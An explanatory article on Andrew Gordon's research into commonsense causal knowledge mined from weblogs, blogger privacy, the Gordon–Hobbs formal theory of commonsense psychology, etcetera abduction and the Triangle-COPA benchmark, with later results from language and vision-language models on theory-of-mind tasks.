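Luo and colleagues also used simple counting, but they counted pairs of words linked by an explicit statement of cause. They searched about 1.6 billion web pages for 53 patterns that signal a cause, such as "A leads to B", "B because of A" and "if A, then B". For each match, they paired every important word on the cause side with every important word on the effect side. From a sentence saying that a storm caused a tremendous amount of damage on the landing beaches, they recorded that "storm" causes "damage", but also that it causes "tremendous" and "beach". They relied on the volume of data to outweigh such meaningless pairs, and ended up with 62.7 million distinct pairs.

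Because each pair has a direction, the system can distinguish "rain causes wet" from "wet causes rain". Luo and colleagues also distinguished two ways in which a cause word i can be tied to an effect word j:

necessity = p(i, j) / (p(i)^α × p(j))

sufficiency = p(i, j) / (p(i) × p(j)^α)

Necessity is high when the effect rarely appears without the cause, as with rainfall and flooding. Sufficiency is high when the cause is usually enough to produce the effect, as with a typhoon and damage. The exponent α controls how much the formulas penalise common words, and Luo and colleagues set it to 0.66. If α were 1, both formulas would reduce to the ratio inside PMI, the measure used in the older method. The system multiplies the two measures, giving each a weight chosen using COPA's development questions.

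Luo and colleagues' method scored 70.2%, answering 24 more questions correctly than PMI had with ten million stories. It used about 10 terabytes of web pages, roughly 270 times as much text as the larger story collection. Luo and colleagues thought there were too few stories for their method, which can use only explicit statements of cause that match one of 53 patterns. A sentence like "I tipped the bottle and it all poured out" matches none of them, so the amount of text matters more than it does for a method that can also learn from such sentences.

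They also tried treating phrases as units, since "catch cold" means something that neither word means alone. This didn't help, because each phrase was much rarer than its individual words, and the average pair appeared only 1.6 times instead of 10.5. Another system did benefit from phrases in 2017, but it answered only six more questions correctly, for a score of 71.4%.

### Borrowing sentences to write stories

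The group also used its collections for fiction. In 2008 Swanson and Gordon presented *Say Anything*, a program in which a person and a computer take turns adding sentences to a story. The computer selects its sentences from millions of weblog stories, so each one was written by a person, usually about unrelated events. If the computer's sentence is odd, the person can explain it in the next one, so mistakes matter less than they do in COPA.

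Roemmele and Gordon's Creative Help (2015) offered a stricter test of the same idea. It suggested the next sentence of a story, which the writer could change or delete. The researchers measured how helpful a suggestion was by how little writers changed it. Suggestions retrieved because they seemed relevant did better than random ones, but the difference was only marginally significant, a poor result for a collection of this size. Finding a story about a similar situation was evidently not enough to tell what should happen next in the writer's own.

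### The people who wrote the stories

The bloggers had posted in public, but few could have expected their stories to be used in research. Privacy became a pressing problem when the group chose 40 stories for a brain-imaging study of how people respond to narratives. The writers described things that others might condemn, such as getting into a fight or putting a child up for adoption. Other researchers asked for copies, and the group worried about exposing the writers.

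In *Privacy Considerations for Public Storytelling*, Wienberg and Gordon (2014) tested how easily the stories could be traced to their original posts. They gave the text of the stories to three people who didn't know where it came from, and allowed them 15 minutes per story to find the original online. These people found 43.5% of the originals on average, with individual results ranging from 31.6% to 55.6%. Searching for whole sentences worked especially well. Finding a post doesn't always reveal its writer's name, but it can lead to the rest of the weblog, and Wienberg and Gordon had noticed that even careful bloggers often revealed who they were. For example, a blogger might post a photograph from a race that showed her number, which could be looked up in the published results.

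The study was about how the writers had framed their behaviour, so instead of paraphrasing the stories, the researchers had them translated into another language and back. This changed the wording but kept the order and purpose of the sentences. A fourth person then found only 5.3% of the originals.

This is a large drop, but it depends on one searcher, who may have been less skilled than the others. When Wienberg and Gordon entered a whole translated story into the group's own story search engine, the original was among the first 14 results about half the time. Translation gave good protection against someone typing phrases into a web search in 2014, but much less against anyone with a collection of the stories and a program for comparing them.

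Under the research guidelines of the time, scientists could generally use public posts freely. Wienberg and Gordon argued that these guidelines were inadequate, since a blogger who writes for a few friends hasn't agreed to a larger audience. They wanted researchers to protect these bloggers even when the law and ethics boards didn't require it.

The collections revealed a small population of bloggers who wrote about their lives every day, in some cases for more than eight years. Wienberg interviewed 11 of them face to face, and a film crew recorded visits to homes around California for a short documentary, *Friends You Haven't Met Yet* (2014). He asked why they wrote so much, who they expected to read it and how much they embellished. Embellishment may matter less for causal knowledge than for biography, because even an invented accident needs a believable cause. Such prolific bloggers are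 a bigger problem for anyone who treats the collections as a picture of ordinary life, since a person who posts every day contributes hundreds of times as many stories as one who posts once a year.

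## A logical theory of how people understand minds

Gordon and Jerry Hobbs spent fifteen years writing axioms for the theory people use every day to understand minds, and published them in September 2017 as *A Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology*. Gordon expected people to talk to computers much as they talk to each other. In *Andrew Gordon on Bubble Guppies, the Demise of the Desktop* (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2015), he points out that a driver may tell a mechanic that an engine is temperamental, and the mechanic will know what sort of fault to look for. A computer would need the same theory to act on such remarks.

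The finished book has 1,400 axioms, according to Dawson's *Everything a Computer Wanted to Know About Humans* (2017). The institute had put the number at 1,600 two years before publication. The axioms make up 29 theories of psychology, on subjects such as memory, goals and emotions, and 16 background theories, on subjects such as time, sets and causality. Hobbs writes on his web page that he and Gordon drafted the psychology first, then wrote axioms for the other concepts they had used.

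In the book's chapter *Formalizing Commonsense Psychology*, Gordon and Hobbs (2017) require a theory to have both coverage and competency. Coverage means having the concepts for everything people ordinarily think about minds, and competency means that a program can solve problems with the axioms. Most researchers had worked on competency, writing a few axioms that solved one puzzle well. They left coverage to organisations such as the company behind Cyc, which rewrote other people's theories in its own format. Gordon and Hobbs settled the coverage first, using their list of 528 concepts. This ruled out some shortcuts, because a theory of goals that solved one puzzle neatly might be useless for the theories of plans and emotions that depended on it.

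Even so, the book contains only a small part of what Hobbs thought a computer would need to imitate human intelligence. He told Dawson that it would take about ten million axioms. He hoped that if people wrote the first 10,000 carefully, computers could learn the rest from those examples.

### Giving events and states names

Ordinary logic can express that Pat flies to Toronto, but the statement has no term for the flight itself, which Pat might want or fear. Hobbs solved this by treating the flight as a thing with a name. In his notation, (fly' e Pat Toronto) means that e is Pat's flying to Toronto. The prime marks the version of "fly" that includes a name for the flight. Hobbs calls e an eventuality, a term that covers both events and states.

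An eventuality may be only possible. A separate statement, (Rexist e), means that it really happens or holds. If e is Pat's flying to Toronto, (goal e Pat) states that Pat wants to fly there without implying that he does. Wanting is a state, so it can have a name too. The theory can then represent other people's beliefs about it, which is necessary for nested thoughts like Woltz's in *The Godfather*.

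### An axiom about goals

Hobbs and Gordon (2010), in *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology*, build up one of the central axioms in stages. The first version is that if someone wants a result, and an action causes that result, then the person wants the action. This fails for people who are mistaken about causes, so the final version depends on what the person believes. In standard logical symbols, where ∧ means "and", → means "if … then" and ∃ means "there is", it is:

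```
goal′(w, r, p) ∧ cause′(c, s, r) ∧ believe(p, c) ∧ etc
   → ∃v [ goal′(v, s, p) ∧ cause(w, v) ∧ subgoal(s, r, p) ]
```

If a person, p, wants a result, r, and believes that s causes r, then, other things being equal, wanting r causes the person to want s as a step towards it. The names w and v stand for the two states of wanting, and c for the causal link that the person believes in.

If Ann wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on, a program can conclude that she wants to flip the switch because she wants the light on. The conclusion holds even if the bulb is dead. The condition (etc) stands for everything else that has to be true, for example that Ann wouldn't rather open the curtains. Without it, the program would conclude that she wanted to do everything she thought would give her light.

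Hobbs and Gordon use the same few concepts to define many others. Trying to do something means taking a step towards it because it is a step towards it. If Pat wants to meet Chris and happens to drive to the shop where Chris is, he isn't trying to meet Chris, because his wish to meet him didn't cause the drive. Succeeding means bringing about the result by trying, and failing means trying without the result occurring. Someone who tries but gets the result only by luck has therefore neither succeeded nor failed, like a student who studies, scores zero on the final exam and passes only because the professor gives everyone an A in protest.

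These distinctions match ordinary usage well, which is good evidence that the definitions capture what people mean. The theory explains less about where goals come from. In *Encoding Knowledge of Commonsense Psychology*, Hobbs and Gordon stipulate that every agent's highest goal is to thrive, and derive all other goals from the agent's beliefs about what leads to thriving. They allow that someone may thrive best by putting the group first, or even by being destroyed. A goal this flexible can serve as the final reason for an action, but it rules out almost nothing a person might do.

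The theory of memory is just as close to the way people ordinarily talk about the mind. In the theory, a mind has a focus of attention and a memory, and each concept in memory is more or less accessible. A concept is forgotten when its accessibility falls below a threshold. Retrieving one concept makes associated concepts more accessible, so a program using the theory could infer that thinking about a party may help someone recall a guest's name.

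The book supplies the reasoning that turns a causal fact into a conclusion about what someone wants, but these axioms don't include the causal facts themselves, such as the fact that switches turn on lights. A program would have to get millions of such facts from elsewhere. Gordon had looked for this kind of knowledge in weblogs.

### Sorting sentences into categories

*An experimental study measuring human annotator categorization agreement on commonsense sentences* tested how clear some of the categories behind the book were. The researchers had some connection to Hobbs, whose institute lists the study among its publications. They took eight of the 48 areas from Gordon's strategy study and asked five people to rate, from 0 to 5, how relevant each area was to each of 200 commonsense sentences. All five raters worked in a US defence research programme on machine common sense.

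The researchers counted a rating of 3 or more as placing a sentence in a category. They then treated each person's choices in turn as correct and scored the other four people's choices against them, using a measure on which guessing would score about 50%. Nearly all the scores for time, space and events were above 70%. All but two of the scores for physical entities, sets, and classes and instances were below 70%. Agreement on world states, and on values and quantities, fell in between.

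Everyone placed "If a chicken lays an egg, then the chicken existed before the egg" under time and events. They could not agree on where to place "Stabbing someone typically expresses love", a false statement from the same true-or-false test. Some saw little difference between sets and classes, and they found sentences about emotions and preferences hard to place.

That last difficulty is unsurprising, because the eight categories were the ones AI researchers already studied and included none of the 30 psychological areas. The study is fair evidence that people can't reliably apply labels such as "sets" to sentences, at least with brief instructions, but it provides no evidence about the psychological categories, which were Gordon and Hobbs's main contribution. Disagreement about labels also doesn't make an axiom wrong, since a sentence about a flock of birds can reasonably involve both a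 set and a class.

### Triangle-COPA

Competency has to be tested differently, by having a program reach a conclusion. Maslan, Roemmele and Gordon published such a test, called Triangle-COPA, in 2015. It has 100 questions about two triangles and a circle that move around a box with a door, as in Heider and Simmel's film. Each question has two possible answers and is available in English, in logic and as a video. Several raters all agreed on the correct answer to each question.

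In one question, a circle and a triangle argue in the house, the circle punches the triangle, and the triangle runs out. It may have left because it feared another attack, or because it wanted the circle to come outside and fight. The logical version lists the argument, the punch and the exit in order, so a program doesn't have to recognise them in a video or work them out from English.

The program can't deduce that someone who leaves is afraid, even though people who are afraid often leave. It has to use abduction, which means reasoning from observations to the assumptions that would best explain them. Hobbs and colleagues proposed in 1993 that people understand language this way, and ranked explanations by giving each assumption a numerical penalty. In *Commonsense Interpretation of Triangle Behavior*, Gordon (2016) replaced the penalties with probabilities and called the method etcetera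 abduction.

### How etcetera abduction works

Each axiom has its own version of the "etc" condition, with a probability attached. One of Gordon's axioms is that if x is angry at y, and the etcetera condition holds, then x chases y. He gave this condition a probability of 0.2, his estimate of how often an angry character chases the one it is angry at. The general definition is

p(etc) = p(conclusion | the axiom's other conditions)

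Other axioms have only the etcetera condition. They let the program assume something without explaining it, at a probability equal to how common it is. For a chase assumed without explanation, Gordon used 0.01.

The program starts from each observation and finds the axioms that could produce it. It then looks for axioms that could produce their conditions, and continues to a fixed depth until only etcetera conditions are left. Wherever two assumptions could be the same one, it tries merging them. It scores each complete set by multiplying the probabilities, which treats the assumptions as independent of each other:

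p(explanation) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that the circle is attacking the triangle, and that an attacker throws a punch with probability 0.3. The victim of an attack becomes afraid with probability 0.5, and a frightened character leaves with probability 0.4. There is a 0.02 chance that the triangle wants a fight outside, and a character who wants one leaves with probability 0.2. The program could also treat the punch and the exit as unrelated events, with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.1. The argument and the order of events contribute the same factors to every explanation, so the table omits them.

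| Explanation | Calculation (invented numbers) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The triangle fears the attack | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.006 |
| The triangle wants a fight outside | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.02 × 0.2 | 0.00012 |
| The events are unrelated | 0.03 × 0.1 | 0.003 |

Fear scores 50 times as high as wanting a fight, so the program gives the correct answer. Fear also scores higher than coincidence, because the attack explains both the punch and the fear but is counted only once. If the program had to assume two separate attacks, the score would fall to 0.0006. Etcetera abduction therefore favours explanations in which one assumption accounts for several events.

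Real explanations have more parts and lower probabilities. In another question, the circle runs up and pushes the small triangle, and the big triangle chases the circle. Gordon's program concluded that the big triangle likes the small one and is angry about the attack. This explanation had a probability of 0.000054, but only its rank among the possible explanations matters.

### What 91 out of 100 is worth

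The program answered 91 questions correctly. For 56 of them, the correct answer was part of the most probable explanation. For the rest, it appeared further down the list but above the wrong answer.

Gordon wrote 136 axioms by hand for the inferences that these questions required, and another 116 for how common each event or state was. He chose the probabilities by intuition. The result doesn't test the book, which appeared the following year. Gordon doesn't describe any of the axioms as coming from it, and they contain very little about time, space, sets and scales, each of which has its own background theory in the book.

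The score is good evidence that the method can express the required reasoning and search through it in seconds. It doesn't measure how well the program would do on new questions. Gordon acknowledges this and credits much of the success to his own work on the axioms. A test of competency would need questions that somebody wrote after the axioms were finished.

Gordon found the nine failures the most interesting part. Seven were about feelings that result from events. When the big triangle pulls the small one away from a hug with the circle, the small triangle and the circle are both unhappy. An axiom for this is easy to write, but a program that only looks for explanations never infers their unhappiness, because it explains nothing that has been observed. Two failures, one of them also about feelings, involved a character who did nothing, such as a triangle that hesitates at the door. These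 failed because the logical version listed only actions. The remaining question had 11 facts to explain, and the search would have taken many hours.

### Language models and moving shapes

Language models soon did better on the English questions without hand-written axioms. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, reported that Flan-T5-XXL, an open model from Google, scored 96%. They doubted that such scores reflected a robust understanding of minds. On a different test, GPT-4 could usually tell where a person would look for an object that had been moved without her seeing. But it was wrong every time when the containers were transparent and she could see the object.

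In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on the TriangleCOPA Benchmark*, Chemburkar, Feng and Gordon (2024) then tested vision-language models on the videos. OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 90 from the English text, and 100 when also prompted to treat the shapes as people. Part of the gain came from the model refusing to answer less often, since refusals counted as wrong answers. The questions had been online for years, so the model may have seen them in training.

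When Chemburkar and colleagues replaced the text with frames from the video, GPT-4V scored 64. LLaVA-1.5, an open model, scored 53, about the same as guessing. Both had trouble with simple questions about where the shapes were relative to the box. Their low scores may therefore reflect poor vision more than a poor grasp of motives, especially as GPT-4V had no difficulty with the motives when given the same events as text. Gordon's program did not have this problem because its input described the events in logic.

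These models are now several generations old. Researchers still use Triangle-COPA, for example in *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), but the more informative recent results on vision come from studies that use similar animations.

Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, generated 500 videos in which two shapes help, hinder or ignore each other. On 100 test videos, people identified the shapes' goals 78% of the time and their relationship 89% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than people. A program called SIMPLE came close to human accuracy, but it was given the shapes' exact paths, while Gemini had to find the shapes in the images. SIMPLE guesses the shapes' goals and strengths, simulates what would happen, and revises its guesses until the simulation resembles the video. Like abduction, this method searches for hidden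 causes that would produce the observed behaviour, but SIMPLE compares exact movements, whereas Gordon's program compares named actions. SIMPLE did worst when the two shapes wanted the same object, identifying 59% of goals correctly, compared with 76% for people.

*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models described short films of two triangles. In some films, one triangle mocks, persuades or deceives the other. The models' descriptions of those films averaged 2.3 out of 5 for how much intention they attributed to the triangles, and all nine models scored below the 4.3 average for typical adults in an earlier study.

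The gap is large, but the experiment put the models at a disadvantage. They saw each film as 16 still frames in one image, while the adults had watched it move. This matters because viewers of Heider and Simmel's film had relied heavily on timing. Only four films involved mockery or something similar, and AI judges scored the models, whereas people had scored the adults. The results are reasonable evidence that these models infer less intention from a page of stills than people do from a film. They don't show how well a model would do with continuous video, and stronger models have come out since.

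### Abduction as a model of how people follow stories

Language models have made hand-written axioms hard to justify as a way to answer questions. Gordon (2025) still defends abduction in *Logical Abduction as a Computational Model of Narrative*. He grants that language models handle stories remarkably well, but thinks this has not yet advanced the scientific understanding of how people do it. Abduction produces a graph that links each action to the beliefs, goals and feelings that would explain it, so a researcher can see why the program selected one story over another.

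His main example is Heider and Simmel's film, which he described as 76 actions. He wrote 81 axioms, for example that someone who is shaking may be afraid. A later version of his program, which works through the actions in batches to limit the search, produced roughly the story that most viewers told. Gordon acknowledges that he engineered the axioms for this one film and that they wouldn't work for another.

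The match with viewers is weak evidence that people reason this way, because he could have adjusted the axioms until they produced the right story. He suggests better tests, such as asking which reordering of the events would change the interpretation most. Some of the data already exist, because Heider and Simmel's viewers told widely varying stories about the reversed film. A good model with the same axioms should therefore find several almost equally probable explanations of that film.

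Gordon also uses abduction to explain why stories are enjoyable. His example is the six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn." As a newspaper advertisement, it probably means that the baby outgrew the shoes. A reader who is told that it is a story also has to explain why anyone would tell it, which the death of a child does and outgrown shoes don't. On this view, a story is a puzzle, and its author has to supply just enough evidence for the audience to find the intended explanation. The idea is plausible for stories that hide something, but less so for those that people enjoy even when they already know the answer.

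Gordon and Ulrike Spierling had earlier applied abduction to a game in which players invent a story from picture cards. They collected eight stories about a baseball player, a heart and a train, and had to write axioms for each one. In 2025 Gordon co-wrote *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, a proposal for a shared body of knowledge. Sharing would spread the work of writing axioms, but contributors would have to agree on how to divide up the subject. That may be difficult, since five people from a single research programme could not agree on what counts as a set.
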